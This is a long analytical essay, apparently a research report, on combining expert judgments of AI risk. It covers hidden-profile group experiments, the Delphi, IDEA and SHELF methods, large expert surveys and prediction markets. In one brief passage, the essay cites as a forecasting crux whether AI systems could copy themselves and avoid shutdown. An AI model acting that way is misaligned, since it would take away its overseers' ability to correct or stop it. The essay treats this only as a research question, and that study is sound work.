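Letting experts see each other's reasons usually helps a little, if they write down their own estimates first and don't have to agree at the end. Specialists with different knowledge have the most to gain, because they may notice some dangers only by talking to each other. But groups are bad at bringing out what only one member knows, and discussion often makes experts' estimates more similar without making them more accurate.

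### Why groups miss what only one member knows

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first of a long series of experiments on how groups share information. In these experiments, a group has to choose the best of several options, such as candidates for a job. The experimenters give some facts to every member and each remaining fact to only one. They distribute the facts so that every member's own facts make the best option look inferior, and they call this a hidden profile.

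*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges choose between two candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is better. All three judges know all of A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses. Each judge therefore counts two strengths and three weaknesses for A, and three strengths and two weaknesses for B. They would vote unanimously for B, and any average of their judgments would also favor B. If they listed everything they knew, they would choose A.

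Groups seldom discuss facts that only one member knows, partly because fewer people can bring them up. Suppose each of three judges has an independent 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one judge knows then comes up 30 per cent of the time, but a fact that all three know comes up 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, of the time.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites its finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members had all the facts. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.56 between decision quality and the proportion of unshared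 facts that the group mentioned. The correlation between decision quality and the proportion of discussion spent on those facts was 0.25. Mentioning each fact once seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

Cash rewards don't solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes repeated a classic version of the experiment but paid groups for choosing the best candidate, and the groups still did worse than they would have by guessing.

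Even sharing every fact may not be enough, because people tend to trust facts that fit their first preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants their own set of facts, then the record of a discussion that contained all the facts. The participants still hardly ever found the right answer.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found the same problem in live discussions. They asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator that prompted quiet members and tracked the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. But only 23 per cent of them chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance.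 If the AI-assisted groups had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen correctly. This is a good argument for using discussion to collect evidence and a calculation to combine it.

A later experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had better results with an AI facilitator that also argued against an early consensus. Of the groups with a facilitator, 56.5 per cent chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of those without one. But a group counted as correct only if all three members chose that candidate, and the facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. When the AI system messaged members privately, groups brought up hardly any more unshared facts about the best candidate (1.9 on average, against 1.7), yet they were right just as often as groups with a shared facilitator.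 Some of the improvement may therefore have come from greater agreement rather than from better use of what members knew.

Other experiments suggest how to run a panel of specialists. Nicholson and colleagues describe one in which 61 per cent of participants found the right answer when they didn't know what the others preferred, and 28 per cent when they did. Among face-to-face groups, 40 per cent succeeded when they exchanged facts first and 7 per cent when they exchanged preferences first. Groups also did better when members knew who had which information. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports that three-person groups did better when members began with different preferences than when they all began with the same wrong one. An organiser should therefore recruit people who disagree, tell them who knows about what, and have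 them exchange evidence before they see each other's estimates.

These experiments probably exaggerate how often real panels fail. The participants are mostly strangers who talk for a few minutes, and the experimenters have arranged the facts to mislead them. Specialists on AI risk have more time, and the evidence each of them holds will not always be misleading. But their task is harder in one way, because a biologist with an important piece of evidence about AI risk usually can't prove to the others what it implies, while participants in the experiments can show that a job candidate with more strengths than weaknesses is better.

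### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. An organiser sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers separately and gives reasons. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much, and the organiser reports the median or mean of the last round. Classic Delphi aimed at consensus, but many later versions do not require it.

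Anonymity prevents a famous professor's opinion from carrying extra weight and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But on an anonymous mixed panel, nobody can tell whether a comment about laboratory work came from a biologist. The organiser could solve this by labelling each comment with the writer's field. Experts also can't question each other directly, so clearing up a simple misunderstanding may take a whole round.

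The IDEA protocol, which SaferAI used with its nine security experts, adds a conversation. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe four steps:

1. Investigate: the experts clarify what the questions mean, look into them and give private estimates. For a probability, they state the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess. Considering the extremes first makes them less likely to fix on one number.
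2. Discuss: the experts see how their estimates compare with the others', and a facilitator helps them question each other's evidence and find out whether they have understood the question differently. They can do this in a meeting, on a call or by email.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second and final estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the final estimates with a formula.

The experts don't have to reach consensus. Hemming and colleagues suggest giving them background data only after they make their first estimates, so that they don't all start from the same figure.

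SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also begins with private judgments, but it aims for agreement. The experts review the evidence together, and each then writes down a range and a middle value. The facilitator shows the group these judgments as curves, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then try to agree on one curve that a "rational impartial observer" who had heard the whole discussion might reasonably accept. Nobody has to adopt this curve as their own opinion, which makes agreement easier. Later versions of the method use an average if the group can't agree, according to *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021).

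In SHELF's final step, the group can give little weight to an estimate whose author couldn't defend it, which a formula can't do. But the result also depends on who argues well and how the facilitator handles the group. Hanea and colleagues know of no study of how much facilitators influence the experts in such panels. They also say nobody has compared IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model in an experiment large enough to show which works best.

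For AI risk, IDEA seems the safest choice. Specialists from different fields need to question each other, and some of their disagreements are too deep for an agreed curve to represent. The evidence on preferences suggests changing IDEA so that the experts exchange reasons before they see each other's estimates. Nobody seems to have tested this order on a panel that estimates risks.

### When experts converge without improving

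After a discussion, experts' estimates usually move closer together. Organisers may take this as a sign of success, but it can happen without any improvement in the group's answer. A simple identity shows why. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of the experts = squared error of their mean + variance of the estimates

Suppose five experts put a risk at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 32 per cent, and the right answer is 4 per cent. Their mean is 10 per cent. Each expert sees the mean and moves halfway towards it, so the estimates become 5.5, 6, 7.5, 10 and 21 per cent. The range has halved and the experts' average squared error has fallen from 167 to 69, but the mean is still 10 per cent. The expert who first said 5 per cent is now further from the right answer.

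The group's average estimate improves only if the experts who are most wrong move the most in the right direction. Seeing the average gives them little reason to move, but learning that an attack depends on a step they had forgotten might give them one. This is the main argument for having experts exchange reasons as well as numbers.

Experiments suggest that structured exchange, such as the Delphi method, generally improves accuracy. In a 2001 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, the last round of a Delphi exercise was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two. Delphi was also more accurate than ordinary group meetings in five of eight comparisons and less accurate in one. But many of these experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, so the participants had little specialist knowledge to share.

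The evidence for IDEA comes from more realistic questions. Its developers tested it in the IARPA forecasting tournament. Hemming and colleagues report that adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process made the answers more accurate. The questions concerned world events that the organisers could soon check, so the result supports using IDEA for near-term questions, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task, more than for rare catastrophes.

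If experts converge by copying each other, the narrow spread of their final estimates makes the group look more certain than its evidence justifies. Organisers should therefore publish the first-round estimates alongside the final ones, and ask everyone who changed their answer what persuaded them.

### The 272-expert study

The largest Delphi study of AI risk is by Saeri and colleagues, whose 24 probabilities were hard to add up. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries through invitations, referrals, professional networks and an open form. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Many worked at universities, and only nine worked for frontier AI companies.

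In September 2025, the participants marked which of the 24 risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they add "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, some with AI-written summaries, and could revise their own answers. The form already contained their earlier answers, so anyone who did nothing kept them. In all, 214 people, or 79 per cent, completed the three rounds.

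The number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe by late 2030 for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Experts in this field | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0 per cent | 12 per cent |
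| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6 per cent | 7 per cent |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8 per cent | 5 to 10 per cent |

With pragmatic safeguards, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

Each column assumes something about what governments and companies will do, so neither is a plain forecast. If pragmatic safeguards have an even chance of being adopted, the figure for dangerous capabilities is about 17 per cent. This figure is rough because Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards in a single sentence and accept that experts may have imagined different ones.

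The word "catastrophic" also covers very different events, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counts. If AI raised the estimated $500 billion annual cost of cybercrime by 4 per cent, the extra losses would total $100 billion over five years. An expert who gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mostly of financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on different harms and that the thresholds may not represent equally severe harm.

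After three rounds of feedback, experts' typical estimates of expected harm were similar, but they still disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

### Can the study rank the risks?

The study's main purpose was to help governments and companies set priorities, but its design makes this difficult because a different group judged each risk, and people chose which group to join. If people work on weapons because weapons alarm them, they will give higher probabilities than outsiders would. Suppose two risks each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the first field attracts worried people who say 20 per cent, and people in the second say 10, the survey will rate the first risk as twice as likely to cause a catastrophe.

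Exchanging reasons does little to correct this, because the people who read the comments on weapons are mostly the same self-selected group who wrote them. A sceptical economist who might have questioned their assumptions would not have been rating that risk.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned about AI than other experts, and especially concerned about their own field. They defend their approach by saying that distinguishing between 24 technical risks requires knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. This is reasonable, since asking everyone about every risk would have replaced informed worry with guesses. They also say that their averages agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that is a weak check, because 2 per cent and 20 per cent would count as agreeing.

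All the participants also answered one question about the full list, which asked them to choose up to three risks they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. If they had chosen three at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. The most popular choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality followed, with 21.6 per cent each.

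This order only partly matches the order by severity. Disinformation and the loss of shared reality were not among the five most severe risks, and overreliance on AI came eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks outside their field because they hear about them often, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture. People could also reasonably worry more about a nearly certain harm than about a worse but unlikely one. Weapons and concentration of power rank near the top on both lists, which is some evidence that they belong there. Small differences in the severity ranking mean very little, since the average scores of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

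Analysts could learn more from the existing answers, which are public. The average participant claimed to know about eight of the 24 risks, which means many people rated the same two risks. Comparing each person's ratings of the two would remove the effect of some people being gloomier than others about everything, but not any tendency to worry most about one's main field. To address that tendency, a future study could also ask a random sample of participants to rate a few risks outside their expertise after reading the specialists' reasons.

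### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk because they haven't talked for long enough. Its earlier tournament on existential risks had found large differences between experts and generalist forecasters. The new study used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

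The organisers chose 22 people with strongly opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

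The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussion was not the only cause of these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if testers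 found such abilities, and the concerned group would be reassured if they didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a typical pair of opponents' 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

Under Bayes' rule, people who start from different probabilities can share all their evidence and still disagree. If a concerned expert puts the risk at 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3), a sceptic puts it at 0.1 per cent (odds of 1 to 999), and both accept a report that multiplies the odds by 10, the concerned expert moves to 77 per cent and the sceptic to 1 per cent. The gap in percentage points triples even though both interpreted the report in the same way. Discussion can remove differences that come from having seen different evidence, but it can't by itself remove differences in where people start.

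The two groups started from different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. These disagreements are about history and what counts as good reasoning, so laboratory results on AI are unlikely to settle them soon.

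Less rational explanations are also possible. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning, and both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That could be sensible, since peers may have noticed something new, but it could also reflect a wish to agree with friends. The study also can't separate the effects of worldview and profession, because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts. Since the organisers picked people for their strong disagreement, a typical panel might converge more.

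The discussion still showed more precisely what the two sides disagreed about. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median sceptic expected that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

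Much of the disagreement between the two groups was therefore about how soon things would happen and which outcomes counted. Averaging their estimates of 0.12 and 20 per cent would have hidden this. Several of the sceptics thought that even a 1 per cent risk was far too high, so the two groups may agree on what to do long before they agree on how large the risk is.

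## What can prediction markets add?

A prediction market lets specialists bet on the parts of a question they understand, and the price combines their bets without anyone deciding whose opinion counts. In AI risk, markets look useful for questions that will be answered within months, such as how the next model will score on a test. They are a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe because traders have little to gain from pricing it correctly.

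### How a price combines what traders know

In the simplest market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of about 30 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is 40 per cent expects to profit by buying, and their purchases push the price up. According to *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), economists have recognised since at least Friedrich Hayek that prices combine many people's beliefs in this way.

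In a prediction market, a virologist who knows nothing about computer networks has no reason to bet on questions about them, so the organiser doesn't need to compare the virologist's test score with a security specialist's. Traders who are often wrong lose money and therefore influence, but rich or overconfident traders have more influence than they should, at least until they lose.

Markets can also handle separate evidence better than averaging does. In an earlier example, a biologist and a machine-learning researcher with separate evidence both said 9.2 per cent, and no average of their answers could reach the correct 50 per cent. In a market, the biologist would move the price from 1 to 9.2 per cent, and the researcher would then move it to 50. If both had read the same report, the researcher would leave the price alone. The researcher needs to know what moved the price to tell these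 cases apart, so traders should be able to post their reasons.

### One trade in numbers

An ordinary market needs two people who want to make opposite bets at the same time, which may rarely happen on a specialised question. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market in which everyone trades with a computer program instead. Anyone can replace the current probability with their own. Once the outcome is known, they receive a score for their probability and pay the score of the person before them. With a logarithmic score, a trader's profit is

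b × ln(new / old)

where "old" and "new" are the probabilities, before and after the trade, of whatever actually happened. The organiser chooses b. A larger b raises the stakes and makes the price move less for each contract bought.

The Good Judgment Project ran a market of this kind during the IARPA tournament, using play money, contracts worth $100 and a b of 250 contracts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the example of a trader who buys 100 contracts when the price is $50. The program raises the price as the trader buys, until it reaches

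$100 × e^(100/250) / (e^(100/250) + 1) = $59.87

The trader pays about $55 per contract, or $5,500 in total. If the event happens, the contracts are worth $10,000 and the profit is about $4,500, which is 250 × ln(0.5987/0.5) × $100. If it doesn't happen, the trader loses the $5,500. A trader who believes the probability is 59.87 per cent expects to make about $490 and can't increase that by buying more or fewer contracts.

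The sponsor pays these profits, but its loss depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade. With b set at $1,000, the sponsor can lose at most $1,000 × ln 2, or $693, on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50 per cent.

### A biologist and a machine-learning researcher in one market

In a combinatorial market, people can also bet on whether one event will happen if another does. Suppose the market puts the chance of an AI capability appearing at 20 per cent, and the chance of an epidemic at 0.5 per cent if the capability appears and 0.2 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of an epidemic is then 0.26 per cent.

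A biologist thinks 0.5 per cent is too low and raises it to 1.5 per cent. With b at $1,000, if the capability appears, the biologist gains $1,099 if an epidemic follows and loses $10 if none does. If the capability never appears, the market cancels the bet. The overall probability of an epidemic rises to 0.46 per cent.

A machine-learning researcher, who has no opinion about epidemics, then raises the chance of the capability from 20 to 90 per cent. The market recalculates the overall risk as 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 1.4 per cent. An analyst would do the same calculation with the law of total probability, but the market repeats it after every trade.

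The two bets don't interfere with each other. Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged, and that no other scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes. So the biologist's conditional bet can't accidentally change the forecast of AI progress.

A combinatorial market can even solve the earlier puzzle in which two people each see one of two coins and must say whether the coins match. If the market also has a question about each coin, each person can bet on the coin they have seen, and the market will combine their bets to show whether the coins match. Similarly, one specialist could bet that an attack needs a certain skill, and another could bet that a new AI system supplies it.

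Someone still has to write a market's questions and link them. A set of 800 yes-or-no questions has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers, and *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) explains that calculating prices for all of them is extremely hard. The usual solution is a Bayesian network that includes only some of the links. If nobody has linked an AI capability to a biological threat, the market treats them as unrelated, the same weakness as in a risk model that omits a pathway.

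IARPA paid for two large trials of combinatorial markets. The first, DAGGRE, covered foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*). Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. One SciCast question was whether Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017, and the market put the probability at slightly more than 50 per cent (George Mason University launch notice, 2014).

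Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that the project had more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and 200 forecasts a day, an average of only one forecast per question every four days. In DAGGRE, a few dozen of several thousand participants produced most of the value, according to *Wanted*, a blog post about the project. SciCast had shut down, at least temporarily, by January 2016 after losing its main IARPA funding, according to Wikipedia's *SciCast* article. The two projects showed that the software works with hundreds of linked questions, but they are much weaker evidence about conditional probabilities of rare disasters, which they did not set out to forecast.

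### Markets against polls of forecasters

Hanson's paper lists successes for simpler markets. In presidential elections, the Iowa Electronic Markets were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. But opinion polls ask people how they will vote, so a fairer comparison would be between a market and a group of people who all state probabilities.

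*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) compares prediction markets with directly stated forecasts in the IARPA tournament. Researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. On 261 world events, the market was more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. The team forecasts beat the market once analysts gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the combined forecasts for calibration. This advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time, which is discouraging for using markets to forecast distant AI risks.

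That market had no automated market maker. When Atanasov and colleagues compared the two designs on 147 questions, Hanson's had an average Brier score of 0.211, against 0.245 for the ordinary market. (These scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale used earlier.) The ordinary market did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, and a market for AI specialists would nearly always have fewer than that. In the final season, the researchers compared Hanson's design with weighted team forecasts on 136 questions:

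| Participants | Market | Weighted team forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The differences between the columns could be due to chance. The differences between the rows are larger and statistically clear, even though the superforecaster groups were less than a third as large as the others. The choice of participants therefore seems to matter more than whether they trade or state probabilities.

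A new panel on AI risk has no forecasting record for weighting its members, so the simple average is probably the better comparison. The simple average scored 0.228 among ordinary forecasters, worse than the market, and 0.166 among superforecasters, slightly better than the market. It isn't obvious which group AI specialists resemble.

Markets were also worse at showing who is good at forecasting. The correlation between a person's ranks in consecutive seasons was 0.20 for traders and 0.38 for people who stated probabilities, perhaps because one large lucky bet can account for much of a trader's profit. An organiser who hopes to weight experts by their performance later should therefore collect probabilities from them as well as trades. This may also improve the forecasts. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with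 the traders' own stated beliefs was more accurate than using prices alone.

### Flu markets with and without health workers

The University of Iowa's influenza markets are the closest precedent for a market of specialists. Polgreen, Nelson and Neumann invited health care workers to trade on future flu levels (*Use of prediction markets to forecast infectious disease activity*). A doctor who saw more flu patients than usual could buy contracts before the official statistics appeared. Palmer (2007) reports in *Bird flu market takes flight* that the traders used educational grants and journal subscriptions as money.

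The medical news site MDedge reports that forecasts made two to three weeks ahead matched the flu level later announced by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) 80 per cent of the time. It is hard to judge how good this is without knowing how often a forecast of no change would have been right.

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) studied flu and measles contracts on Polymarket, a betting platform open to the public. Across 16 weekly flu markets, Polymarket's forecasts were better than only about a sixth of the individual models that research groups submit to the CDC. The best mixture of the market and the CDC's combined forecast gave the market no weight under two of the three scoring methods. For measles, a simple statistical model that used only past case counts beat the market in every month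 studied.

The traders also made elementary mistakes. The flu contracts concerned cumulative totals, which can't fall, yet traders in the first market put 7.8 per cent of the probability on totals lower than the number already recorded. Trading averaged only $15,000 to $25,000 a week, so traders could make little money by correcting such errors.

The contrast with Iowa suggests that a market needs specialists, or at least people with relevant knowledge. A 2024 review, *Trouble on the horizon*, reports that disease markets have forecast outbreaks better than other methods, and that their organisers generally screen participants for background knowledge. But the studies used different benchmarks, and Dudley and Magdaleno covered only one platform and one season. Even so, an organiser who simply listed AI risk questions on a public site would probably get prices more like Polymarket's for flu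 than Iowa's.

### What people are betting on in AI

Trading on the Kalshi exchange came to about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (2026), but individual AI questions can attract far less. By early November, people had traded $319,365 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, and traders gave a 66 per cent chance to a value between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion. In October, Polymarket traders put the chance of the "AI bubble" bursting by the end of the year at 6 per cent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Neither price is much use to a risk analyst, because both questions are about money rather than harm. A company can be both valuable and dangerous, and a bubble can burst for purely financial reasons.

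Forecasting platforms publish probabilities for AI catastrophes, but Saeri and colleagues found that these agree only roughly with experts' estimates. We can learn more from near-term questions that have been answered. On the two described earlier, panels underestimated how soon AI would match virologists and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. A market might have done better on both if people who had seen early test results had been allowed to trade.

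### Why prices for catastrophes mislead

A contract on human extinction is worthless to its owner if it pays out. Less extreme disasters have a similar problem, because money may buy less afterwards or the exchange may no longer exist. Suppose every trader thinks a disaster has probability p, and that a dollar after the disaster is worth only v times as much to them as a dollar without it. They will buy and sell at a price of

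pv / (pv + 1 − p)

If everyone believes the risk, p, is 10 per cent and v is 0.1, the price will be only 1.1 per cent. For a smaller disaster that leaves people short of money, v may be greater than 1. If v is 3 and p is still 10 per cent, the price will be 25 per cent, because traders use the contract as insurance.

Even without this distortion, very low prices are unreliable. In the Anthropic market, a contract against a value above $2.5 trillion cost 99.8 cents in November 2026. A buyer could make at most 0.2 cents and might have to wait until the end of 2027, by which time a savings account would have paid more. So a trader who thinks the probability is 0.01 per cent has almost no reason to push the price down that far. Hanson's rule doesn't change this. With b at $1,000, someone who lowers a price from 1 to 0.1 per cent gains $9 if there is no disaster and loses $2,303 if there is one.

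A good overall record doesn't help much when the question is the risk of a catastrophe. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), a report on the company's own markets, finds an average calibration error of less than one percentage point across 1,141 questions. That is excellent for elections, but an error of one percentage point could be the difference between a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 1 per cent risk.

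Traders and organisers may also disagree about whether a contract should pay. For example, they may dispute whether an attack was AI-enabled if the attacker used a chatbot to plan it but might have managed anyway. The contract needs a single answer, and traders who expect a dispute will bet partly on how the judge will rule. A panel can instead discuss such cases and give separate answers for each.

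### Manipulation and bets on harm

Companies have reason to want their products to look safe. Suppose a developer lowers the price of an accident from 5 to 0.5 per cent in a market with b at $1,000. If there is no accident, as is likely, the developer makes $46. Even if the true risk is 5 per cent, its expected loss is only about $71. Other traders can profit by moving the price back, but only if they notice the change and know it is wrong. A sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by raising b, but this also increases the subsidy.

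*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* also explains that traders can manipulate a conditional market for free when its prices influence which condition is met. For example, a company that opposes a new safety rule could bid up the probability of a disaster under that rule. If the government then drops the rule, the market cancels the company's bets and returns its money.

Inside knowledge is a more difficult problem because the bets that make prices more accurate can also reveal secrets. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders' bets have been exposing military plans. Similarly, an AI company's employee who had seen worrying test results could move the price of a contract on whether a new model has a dangerous capability. The price change would help a regulator, but potential attackers would also infer from it that the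 model was worth trying.

Someone could also bet on a cyberattack and then carry it out. In a market with small stakes the profit would be modest, but the stakes would have to grow to attract more informed traders. Dudley and Magdaleno see the same problem in disease markets, where more trading would put more money on outcomes that public health workers are trying to prevent. Limiting the market to invited specialists with small stakes would reduce these dangers, but it would also exclude some people with useful knowledge.

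### Rewards that don't depend on a catastrophe

One solution is to bet on short-term indicators, such as test scores, the number of ransomware attacks or the results of laboratory trials. Traders are paid within months, and a disaster is unlikely to prevent the payment. But someone still has to decide what the indicators imply about the final harm. In the debate between AI sceptics and concerned experts, the researchers expected even one of the best indicators to narrow the disagreement only slightly.

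Conditional markets help with only part of this. In the earlier example, the machine-learning researcher is paid as soon as the capability appears or the deadline passes. The biologist, who bet on an epidemic if the capability appears, may have to wait years and faces all the problems of low prices. It would be better to ask the biologist about a milder outcome, such as how many novices will complete a harmless laboratory task if a model reaches a given test score.

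Organisers can also reward people for predicting another panel's answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. Two panels consider the same question separately, and each member earns more the closer their forecast is to the other panel's median. If everyone expects the other panel to look carefully for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. Organisers can reward members without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, so the method works even for questions about extinction.

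The method has a serious weakness for a panel of specialists. Suppose a biologist has unpublished evidence that a risk is 20 per cent, and knows that the other panel hasn't seen it and will say 1 per cent. The biologist earns the most by saying 1 per cent. The method therefore penalises people for reporting knowledge that only they have, which is the main reason for consulting specialists. It also can't detect an error that both panels share.

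A related method, peer prediction, estimates forecasters' skill by comparing their forecasts with other people's. Using these estimates to combine forecasts improved accuracy in a test on 14 collections of human forecasts. However, the test questions eventually had known answers, and agreement with others is probably a better sign of skill on ordinary questions than on ones where a lone specialist may be right.

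The organiser could also pay people for predicting what a thorough investigation will conclude. They might collect forecasts on 100 claims, then choose ten at random for an investigator to study. Since nobody knows in advance which ten will be chosen, forecasters have a reason to take all 100 seriously. This suits AI risk better than predicting another panel's judgments, because a specialist with unusual evidence can expect a reward if they can show it to the investigator. The investigator's mistakes remain a problem, because forecasters earn money by predicting those too.

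An organiser could test much of this cheaply in a private market for invited specialists. With twenty yes-or-no questions, starting odds of 50% and b set at $1,000, the sponsor could lose at most about $13,900, even if the market allowed bets on combinations of questions. The specialists would probably also need to be paid for their time, since Laskey and colleagues found that small payments for activity produced large bursts of trading on SciCast, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

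## Can generalist forecasters or AI models supply the whole picture?

An organiser could also ask specialists only for facts and arguments, and get the probability from a skilled generalist forecaster or an AI model that has read the literature of every field. Generalists have done about as well as specialists on short-term questions, and the best AI forecasting systems are now roughly level with top human forecasters. But these results come from ordinary questions rather than rare catastrophes, so organisers should compare estimates from generalists and AI models with the specialists' estimates instead of replacing the specialists.

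### One reader for all the evidence

A generalist who reads all the specialists' arguments can see whether two of them rely on the same report, which a pooling formula can't detect. The generalist may also notice a danger that appears only when the specialists' findings are combined.

De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI model can read far more than any person. Human forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. For example, the company's system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question about Ethiopia.

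The proposal only works if specialists can put what they know into words. A biologist who has watched many students fail at a procedure may have a good sense of how hard it is without being able to justify a number. The reader also has to decide whom to believe when specialists disagree. If one specialist is far more worried than the others, a reader with no training in the field may side with the majority, or with whoever writes best.

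### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of specialists and generalists on these questions ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, biological or nuclear risks. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning. The institute paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

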